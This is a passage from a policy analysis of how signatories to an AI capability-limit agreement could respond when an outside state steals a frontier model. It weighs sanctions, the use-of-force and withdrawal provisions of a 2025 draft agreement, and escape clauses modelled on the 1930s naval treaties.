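If only one country imposes sanctions, the target can move its business elsewhere. The American government thinks the Russian broker's owner set up the affiliate in the Emirates partly to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts. To persuade other countries to join, the victim's government may have to reveal how it identified the thief, which could expose an agent or secret access to the thief's network. Other governments may also fear retaliation. The Chinese government promised "necessary measures" after the Ding sanctions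 and said that China's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets.

The 2022 American act protects only the trade secrets of American citizens, residents and organizations, so the United States could not use it to impose sanctions for the theft of a model from a French or Chinese laboratory. Members of the agreement would therefore need matching laws that protect each other's companies, and an agreed standard of evidence.

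Sanctions give their target a reason to change only if it knows how to get them lifted. The 2022 act sets no such conditions. The obvious demand after a theft is that the target delete the model, but nobody can verify deletion. Members that insisted on proof would have to keep their sanctions forever, and those that accepted a promise could easily be fooled. Members could instead demand steps they can check, such as closing a public service that runs on the model or placing large clusters under inspection.

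### How often sanctions succeed

The best-known dataset on economic sanctions is in the 2007 edition of *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues. It covers 204 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They gave each case one score from 1 to 4 for how far the target met the demand, and another from 1 to 4 for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was at least 9.

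| Goal of the sanctions | Cases | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |
| All | 204 | 34% |

The political scientist Robert Pape disputed an earlier edition of the dataset, which counted 40 successes in 115 cases. He accepted only five of the 40, about 4 percent of all cases, and attributed 18 others to military force or the threat of it. Much of the dispute arises because Pape asked whether sanctions could replace force, while the dataset measured whether they had helped.

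The first edition of a newer collection, the Global Sanctions Data Base, covers 729 cases from 1950 to 2016. In its data, the success rate of sanctions rose until about 1995 and then fell. Datasets of imposed sanctions also leave out the cases where sanctions succeed most easily, in which a government gives in to a threat or is deterred from doing what would trigger them.

Giving up a frontier model that a state considers vital to its security would be a major policy change, so sanctions would probably succeed less than 30 percent of the time. That figure comes from cases in which those imposing sanctions usually knew whom to punish. Sanctions are more likely to work for smaller demands, such as closing a commercial service or handing over a broker.

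### US sanctions on Pakistan's nuclear program

Pakistan's enrichment program, which A. Q. Khan built with stolen centrifuge designs, was a test of whether the United States would maintain sanctions on a country whose help it needed. Congress had passed laws in 1976 and 1977 that cut off most aid to countries importing enrichment or reprocessing technology without full safeguards. President Carter applied them to Pakistan in April 1979.

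In December 1979 the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington wanted to send weapons to the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. In 1981 Congress allowed a six-year waiver of sanctions, and the Reagan administration offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid. The Pressler Amendment of 1985 required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Presidents did so through 1989, even though Pakistan already had enough enriched uranium for a weapon. In 1990, after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan, President George H. W. Bush declined to certify and most aid stopped.

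After Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, the United States imposed new sanctions but eased them within months. It lifted most of the rest after the September 11 attacks, when it again needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan.

Because of the waivers, we can't know whether steady pressure would have stopped Pakistan. It is doubtful, since Pakistan saw the bomb as its answer to India's. The waivers also show how much a penalty depends on the other interests of the state imposing it. The 2022 act has a similar waiver, and a state that hosts an important military base or supplies essential minerals could reasonably expect to benefit from it.

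Sanctions may do more to prevent nuclear weapons programs than to end existing ones. Nicholas Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that the American sanctions laws of the 1970s deterred states that depended on the United States, and that most of the states that pursued nuclear weapons anyway were less dependent. If the same holds for AI, sanctions would work best when members threaten them before any theft and the target state has a lot of trade to lose.

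### The 2015 US–China understanding

In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 President Obama signed the executive order on cyber sanctions, and that summer American officials indicated that they might use it against Chinese companies. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage.

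The security company FireEye reported in June 2016 that Chinese groups were breaking into far fewer networks, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. Possible causes include the American charges, Xi's reorganization of the armed forces, and a shift to more careful hacking that FireEye was less likely to see.

The improvement did not last. In 2018 the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese cyber theft had continued. That December, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with a long hacking campaign against technology service providers, and several allied governments also publicly blamed China.

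Under the threat of sanctions, a rival great power promised not to hack for commercial gain, and it may have kept that promise for a while. However, the promise included no inspections or agreed penalties, and it covered no other kind of theft. A government could have claimed to be keeping its word even if it stole a model for its armed forces or recruited an engineer to copy one.

### Articles XI and XII of the 2025 draft

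Article XI of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues deals with complaints between members. An accused member has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to provide clarification. If that does not settle the matter, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can call for sanctions, but it can also order more monitoring, make the state give up AI hardware or recommend action under Article XII.

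Article XII lets a member act when it has credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to build or deploy superintelligence. Members may still act against a state that has withdrawn. Except in emergencies, members should first use trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, they may sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or disable or destroy its hardware by military force.

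The article also requires any action to be necessary and proportionate, and to end once the threat has gone. The acting state must publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or seek regime change. Other members promise not to retaliate or treat the action as aggression. The Council reviews each action afterwards.

Stealing a model would not trigger Article XII by itself. Members would have to show that the thief was working toward superintelligence, for example by training the model far past the limit. They would not have to prove where the model came from, which is the hardest part of a sanctions case.

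Scher and colleagues defend the article by arguing that the threat of force is central to the agreement. A state that wrongly sees superintelligence as a prize may ignore sanctions, but it has less reason to start a project it expects others to destroy. They also think states would act in an emergency whatever a treaty's terms, so written conditions could make such action more predictable and harder to abuse. Their precedents include Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

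The UN Charter forbids the use of force except with the Security Council's approval or in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many governments would also accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but training an AI model is far from an imminent attack. The draft claims that self-defense may require acting earlier because the danger is so large and could arrive so fast. States outside the agreement have not accepted that claim, and the members' promise not to call a strike aggression does not bind the state they bomb. The Charter also overrides conflicting treaties.

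A strike on one data center could escalate if the target took it for the start of a wider war. Against a nuclear-armed great power, this risk could make the threat of a strike either not credible, or catastrophic if carried out. A small state might have no clear target, since the 32 chips that run a stolen model could sit in an ordinary office. The threat is most usable against a middle power with a few large sites, but even then a strike would destroy chips and leave copies of the weights elsewhere.

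**False attribution.** In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq based on intelligence about weapons that did not exist. Evidence about AI could be weaker, because a data center looks much the same from outside whether it is training a dangerous model or running a chatbot. The deadlines for answering a complaint protect only members. The Council may ask a non-member for information, but the draft gives the non-member no right to a hearing before an attack. The later review offers little protection if the attacker is the United States or China, because the Council acts by consensus and either could block a finding against itself.

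Members could reduce these dangers by requiring independent technical experts to review the evidence first and by giving an accused outsider a few days to open the suspected site. The delay would be dangerous only if the project were within days of success.

### Penalties for theft and penalties for use

The less likely a thief thinks punishment is, the harsher the sanctions must be to deter it. Suppose members have a 60 percent chance of discovering a theft, a 50 percent chance of convincingly identifying the thief and a 50 percent chance of agreeing on sanctions. The thief then faces a 15 percent chance of punishment, so its losses from sanctions would have to be more than about 6.7 times the model's value to it. If members raised all three chances to 80 percent, the risk of punishment would be 51 percent, and losses of about twice the model's value would be enough.

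Once a state has stolen a model, a permanent penalty for the theft gives it no reason to avoid using the model, because the penalty is the same whether or not it does. Sanctions that last only while the state runs the model can still persuade it to stop. If running the model brings the state 3 units of benefit a year and the sanctions do 4 units of harm a year, the state is better off stopping. Members would also have several years to detect the use, whereas the theft itself may take only days.

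How much they could detect depends on what the state does with the model:

| Use | What it requires | Chance that members notice |
|---|---|---|
| Secret hacking or military planning | A few dozen chips | Low |
| Selling access abroad | Many chips, customers and payments | High |
| Training a much stronger successor | Thousands of chips for months | Fairly high |
| Giving copies to other states | A hard drive or a network connection | Low, until a recipient uses it |

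Penalties for use therefore work best against the middle power, which needs many chips to profit from the model or improve it. They would miss a small state that used the model only for espionage. Members could also be wrong about whose model a foreign company was selling. Penalizing any model above the capability limit, whatever its origin, would avoid that problem but would punish outsiders for breaking a rule they had never accepted.

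Penalties for theft work better against people and companies than against governments. An engineer thinking of selling a model, or a broker thinking of buying one, has to consider the risk of prison, travel bans and frozen bank accounts. These penalties can also apply to failed attempts, and they don't depend on tracing a later model to its source.

Members should keep some of their strongest sanctions in reserve. If they imposed all their sanctions as soon as they discovered a theft, the thief would face no further penalty for passing the model to other states. Moderate sanctions for the theft, with much heavier ones for sharing the weights or training the model past the limit, would give the thief a reason to do neither.

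## Clauses that let members respond to outsiders' advances

If sanctions fail and an outsider keeps improving a stolen model, members have to decide whether to stay at the capability limit. An escape clause sets the terms on which they may stop observing it. Negotiators can choose among four designs:

| Design | Effect | Example | Weakness if an outsider steals a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full withdrawal | One member leaves for good | The US left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 | Inspections of that member end, and others may follow it out |
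| Temporary suspension | Obligations pause, then resume | The 1936 naval treaty in wartime | There is no ceiling during the pause |
| Measured increase | The limit rises by a stated amount | The battleship limit in 1938 | Members cannot unlearn what they develop |
| Expiry with renewal | The agreement ends on a set date unless members extend it | New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty | The date has nothing to do with the outsider's progress |

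Treaties vary widely in how easily a state can leave. Huikuri (2023) notes that a country can quit the International Monetary Fund at any time, but the Paris Agreement barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. The Energy Charter Treaty continues to protect existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves.

Negotiators could also omit an escape clause. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a member could then usually withdraw only with everyone's consent. It might instead claim a fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members could qualify. But the convention generally requires that the parties did not foresee the change, and parties that agreed to export controls and trade bans against outsiders plainly foresaw it.

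When President George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the ABM Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defenses, he cited threats from outsiders. He said the treaty hindered protection against "future terrorist or rogue-state missile attacks."

### Flexibility and abuse

An escape clause makes joining an agreement less risky, but it also gives members an easy way to break their promises. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, modeled this trade-off with two countries that negotiate a trade agreement and then repeatedly set their trade barriers. An unexpected shock, such as a new foreign competitor, sometimes puts a government under heavy pressure to protect an industry. Without an escape clause, the government may break the agreement and provoke retaliation that ends it. The clause lets it break a rule temporarily, accept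 an agreed penalty and return to compliance. Governments also find it easier to sign, because they are less afraid of being bound by a bad agreement.

The price has to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose membership is worth 8 to a government, and exceeding the limit brings it 3 in an ordinary year but 12 in a year when an outsider is catching up:

| Cost of using the clause | Ordinary year | Year with a threat |
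|---|---|---|
| 2 | Uses the clause, gaining 1 | Uses the clause, gaining 10 |
| 5 | Complies | Uses the clause, gaining 7 |
| 10 | Complies | Leaves the agreement, gaining 4 instead of 2 |

In this example, any cost between 3 and 8 keeps the government compliant in ordinary years and inside the agreement in an emergency. Trade agreements often impose this cost as compensation, such as lower tariffs on other goods. An AI agreement could require fuller access for inspectors or payment for other members' security.

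A notice period can also discourage abuse. *Exit, No Exit*, by Koremenos and Nau (2010), is the standard study of how treaties handle withdrawal. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) draws on it to explain that the right to leave reassures a government that is considering joining, while a long notice period protects it from sudden opportunism by others.

The theory fits AI only partly. A government can remove a tariff once the pressure has passed, and its partners tolerate the lapse because they may need the same leniency later. A member that trains a more powerful model cannot undo the advance, even by deleting the weights, because its engineers still know how to build one.

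### The London Naval Treaty of 1930

In 1930 Britain, the United States and Japan agreed to limit their cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy, rivals in the Mediterranean, did not accept those limits, so the other three added Article 21, which let them exceed the limits in response to shipbuilding by outsiders. It became known as the "escalator" clause.

The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, as reproduced by NavWeaps, let a member exceed its limits if it believed that new construction by an outsider materially affected its security. The member had to tell the others how much it would add and why, but did not need their consent. The others could then make proportionate increases in the same types of ship.

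Britain invoked the clause in July 1936. European states had laid down or planned more than 70 submarines, according to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), and Britain wanted destroyers to counter them. It decided to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers that it was due to scrap, on top of the 150,000 tons it was allowed.

The United States then announced that it would "very reluctantly" keep 40,000 tons too. Japan's smaller destroyer allowance entitled it to keep about 28,000 tons, but it had only 11,059 tons of old destroyers, so it also claimed 15,598 tons of submarines (Horowhenua Chronicle, *Old Naval Vessels*, 1936). Britain had not named submarines, so Washington suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 separately. The American officials Turner and Dooman met a Japanese diplomat and attached to their memorandum of the meeting a statement accepting Japan's right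 to be "the sole judge" of its own security needs.

Britain's 40,000 tons had become about 107,000 tons across three navies, although European submarines were mainly a British problem. The New Zealand Herald complained that a Mediterranean dispute had "stretched across the world to the Pacific." The practical harm was small because the ships were old, but the episode shows that one member's response to an outsider can lead the other members to expand too.

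### The 1936 treaty and the battleship increase of 1938

The limits in the 1930 treaty were due to expire at the end of 1936. Japan walked out of talks on a replacement after the other powers rejected its demand for an equal fleet. Britain, France and the United States signed a looser treaty in March 1936. Norman Davis, the chief American delegate, told senators that the earlier treaties had been too rigid and that this one might last longer (Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*).

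The new treaty limited the size of ships but not their number. A battleship could displace up to 35,000 tons and carry guns of up to 14 inches. The gun limit would rise to 16 inches if any of the five powers in the 1922 Washington naval treaty had not accepted it by April 1, 1937, and Japan did not. The naval historian Matthew Wright, writing for Navy General Board, explains that the increase came too late for Britain's next battleships because the Admiralty had to order their guns by late 1936. The United States was on a different schedule and could switch to the larger guns.

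Article 25 dealt with outsiders that broke the limits. The text published by the National Library of New Zealand sets out the steps:

1. An outsider authorizes, builds or acquires a ship that exceeds the limits.
2. A member that needs to respond tells the others exactly how far it will depart from the limits, and why.
3. Members consult to keep the departure as small as possible.
4. Three months after the first notice, every member may depart from the limits, subject to anything they have agreed.

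By early 1938 the members suspected that Japan was building oversized battleships, and in February Japan refused to reveal its plans. On March 8 US Secretary of State Hull wrote that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a breach by an outsider (*The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, 1938). The United States nevertheless agreed to use Article 25. Hull proposed arguing that Japan's secrecy left the members no choice but to believe the reports (*The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*).

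The members then disagreed about the new limit. The United States at first wanted none. At a meeting on April 12, British officials argued that even a high limit was better than none, and the French feared that removing the limit would set off a building race in Europe (Kennedy, in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*). Britain preferred about 40,000 tons, partly because its home dockyards could not take much wider ships. In May, Hull offered a choice between 45,000 tons and complete freedom for every member.

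On June 30 the three governments raised the limit to 45,000 tons, an increase of 29 percent, and kept the 16-inch gun limit. Britain's navy minister, Duff Cooper, told Parliament that this was more than Britain wanted but the lowest figure on which all could agree (Hansard, 1938). Britain promised to build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being. Germany, which had a separate naval treaty with Britain, accepted the new limit the same day.

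The United States built its Iowa-class battleships to the new limit. Britain began two ships of about 40,550 tons but never finished them. Papers Past's *Navy Strength* reported that Japanese naval circles said the American decision would compel them to build bigger ships. But Japan had already begun the battleship Yamato in November 1937, and it displaced more than 60,000 tons when finished. The members were right that Japan was exceeding their limit, but the American and British estimate of at least 43,000 tons was far too low.

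Consultation preserved a common ceiling that Washington had been ready to abandon, and members agreed on the increase within the three months. War broke out 14 months later, so it is unclear whether the new ceiling would have lasted. The main weakness was that members treated secrecy as proof. An AI agreement could not accept secrecy as proof, because most outsiders would refuse to describe their military AI, so members could invoke the clause on the first day.

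### Finke's four months and the draft's twelve

Finke proposes a five-year agreement with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which an outsider that was far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data center. Companies have built a frontier data center in as little as four months, so members would be free to respond by the time the outsider's data center was ready. Of the 86 international agreements that Koremenos and Nau analyzed, about 28 percent have notice periods of four months or less.

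Finke includes the withdrawal clause largely on the assumption that a capable outsider may exist. If there were no such outsider, Finke would omit the clause, citing the relative success of the 1922 Washington treaty and disputes over withdrawals from the ABM Treaty and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During the agreement's five years, a new organization would propose conditions for gradually raising the compute limit. If members could not agree on conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

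The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues has no end date. Under Article XV, a member may leave if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must either place its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under control approved by the Executive Council or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues want these barriers because if one country left to race for superintelligence, others could follow.

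A member could not use Article XV to race an outsider, because it would leave the agreement without the chips it needed. The draft instead provides flexibility through the Executive Council, where Washington and Beijing could raise the limit within days if they agreed. If only one of them felt threatened, it would have to persuade the other or break the agreement.

Scher and colleagues also suggest optional switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters. These would make cheating harder, but either country could also use them to prevent the other from responding to an outsider.

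### Both proposals on a timeline

Suppose the middle power from the earlier examples, with 10,000 H100-equivalents, steals a member's model on March 1, 2030. The victim discovers the theft on April 1. On May 1 the outsider begins training the model further with 10^26 FLOP, which takes 116 days and ends on August 25. Members' intelligence agencies detect the run on June 1. A member with 100,000 H100s could do the same amount of training in 12 days once it was free to start.

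| Clause | When a member may start | When its run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Finke, notice on discovering the theft | August 1, 2030 | August 13, 2030 |
| Finke, notice on detecting the run | October 1, 2030 | October 13, 2030 |
| Three months' notice, as in 1936, on detecting the run | September 1, 2030 | September 13, 2030 |
| Draft, change of limit by consensus | When the United States and China agree | 12 days later |
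| Draft, withdrawal on detecting the run | June 1, 2031, without its large clusters | Never, unless it rebuilds them |

Finke's four months would work if the outsider had to build a data center first, which is the scenario they were designed for. If it started building on May 1, its run would not end until late December. But theft lets the outsider start from a finished model on chips it already has, and members that waited for evidence of the run would finish seven weeks after the outsider. Discovering the theft early helps more than shortening the notice period by a month.

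Even an immediate response could be too late for a smaller run, since the same outsider could do 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning in 28 hours. No consultation could finish in time, so members would have to prevent such runs or accept the results.

### A trigger for theft

A theft alone is a poor reason to raise the limit, because the outsider passes the members only if it improves the model. A clause could therefore allow stronger responses as the evidence of an advance grows:

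| What members have established | Response | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has probably copied a model | Members tighten security and investigate | The investigation finds no theft |
| An outsider has the model | Members cut off its chips and prepare a training run without starting it | The outsider puts its large clusters under inspection |
| The outsider is training past the limit | Members try to stop the run and begin consultations on a higher limit | Inspectors confirm that the run has stopped |
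| The outsider's model is above the limit | Members raise the limit to that model's estimated level, for six months | The six months pass without a vote to renew |

To gather evidence of an outsider's advance, members could test a public model directly. They would have to estimate a secret model's ability from the outsider's chips, electricity use and training time, perhaps with help from a defector. The error in 1938 shows how far off such estimates can be. A theft followed by a large training run should count as stronger evidence than either alone. Members should not need to prove the model's origin, as under the draft's Article XII.

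The 1930 clause let each member judge its own needs, which made it quick to use and easy to abuse. Under the draft, the United States or China could block any increase in the limits. As a compromise, a panel of technical experts, none from the country that lost the model, could be given two weeks to publish a finding. Members would vote on a response only if the panel confirmed the threat. The great powers would probably insist on keeping their vetoes, but a published finding would at least make an unreasonable veto embarrassing.

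Members could respond to an outsider's advance with one jointly supervised training run instead of letting every member do its own. The new model would still exist after permission to train expired, so members would need to decide in advance who may use it, and lock it away if the outsider backs down.

### False alarms, staged thefts and secret preparation

Real threats may be rare enough that most alarms are false. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance in a given year that an outsider is training past the limit. Intelligence agencies detect a real run 90 percent of the time, but raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time when there is none. An alarm is then correct only 32 percent of the time. If members also require confirmation from a second, equally reliable source, 81 percent of confirmed alarms are correct, but members detect only 81 percent of real runs. These figures assume that the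 two sources err independently, which they would not if both relied on the same defector.

A government that regretted joining could stage a theft by leaving a model badly guarded or secretly giving it to a friendly outsider, and then demand a higher limit. Companies that want to resume development would have a similar motive. Finke expects developers to put substantial effort into satisfying any condition for relaxing the limit, whatever its purpose. Members could reduce the temptation by barring the victim from the joint training run if its security fell below an agreed standard. Barring every victim would be a mistake because companies would then hide real thefts.

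An outsider could also stage a threat, for example by filling a data center with old chips and leaking false plans, in the hope that members would panic and abandon their agreement. Requiring a second source would help here too, as would limiting the increase to what the evidence supports.

Some members may prepare before any trigger occurs. Japan began designing what became the Yamato class in 1934, while the old treaties still bound it. An AI company could similarly collect data, write training code and plan experiments so that it could start on the first permitted day. Finke points out that a known expiry date makes this easier to plan.

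A ban on all preparation for an emergency training run would leave honest members in Britain's position in 1936, when the naval treaty's limit on gun size rose too late for the battleships Britain was ordering. Members could instead keep one approved plan for such a run, with inspectors holding part of the authorization needed to start it. Inspections of a departing member should also continue throughout its notice period, or it could use those months to train a model in secret.

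### Better models to steal

Members that respond to a theft by advancing create a better model for the outsider to steal next. Suppose each theft leads them to raise their best model by 10 points on a capability index, and p is the chance that spies also steal each new model. The expected total increase after the first theft is

10 × (1 + p + p² + …) = 10 / (1 − p)

Members would raise their best model by an average of 12.5 points if p is 0.2, 20 points if p is 0.5, and 50 points if p is 0.8. If they don't fix the weakness that allowed the first theft, an increase meant to keep them ahead could mostly help the thief.

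Matching increases the risk of theft. If ten members respond as the United States and Japan did in 1936, there may be ten new models to steal. A single joint model at one well-guarded site would limit the risk. Members would have to trust whoever controlled the site, but any shared limit already requires them to trust one another's security.

### Raising the limit, securing weights or stopping the outsider

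Raising the limit can restore members' military lead, but it does little to reduce the danger that someone will lose control of a superintelligent system. It would probably increase that danger, because a second group of developers would be moving toward such a system. A better model might still help members find and repair software weaknesses before the outsider exploited them, so a narrow exception for defense could be worthwhile.

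If the outsider is a small state, members have little reason to invoke an escape clause, because the state lacks the chips to pull ahead soon. They could use the time to secure their model weights. A middle power is a more urgent problem, but members could first try to stop it by cutting off supplies, bargaining or, as a last resort, using force. Meanwhile, they could prepare a higher limit in case those efforts failed.

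The case for letting members exceed the limits is strongest when the outsider is a rival great power, because supply cuts and force are least likely to stop one. Raising the limits by a measured amount would let the remaining members respond while keeping some common ceiling. Britain and France persuaded Washington to take this approach in 1938. If members instead withdrew one by one, each would set its own pace without inspection.

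Members could make better security a condition of any increase in the capability limit. The company whose model was stolen would have to fix the weakness the thieves used, and independent testers would try to copy a dummy set of weights from the site chosen for the new model. If the testers succeeded, the training run would have to wait.
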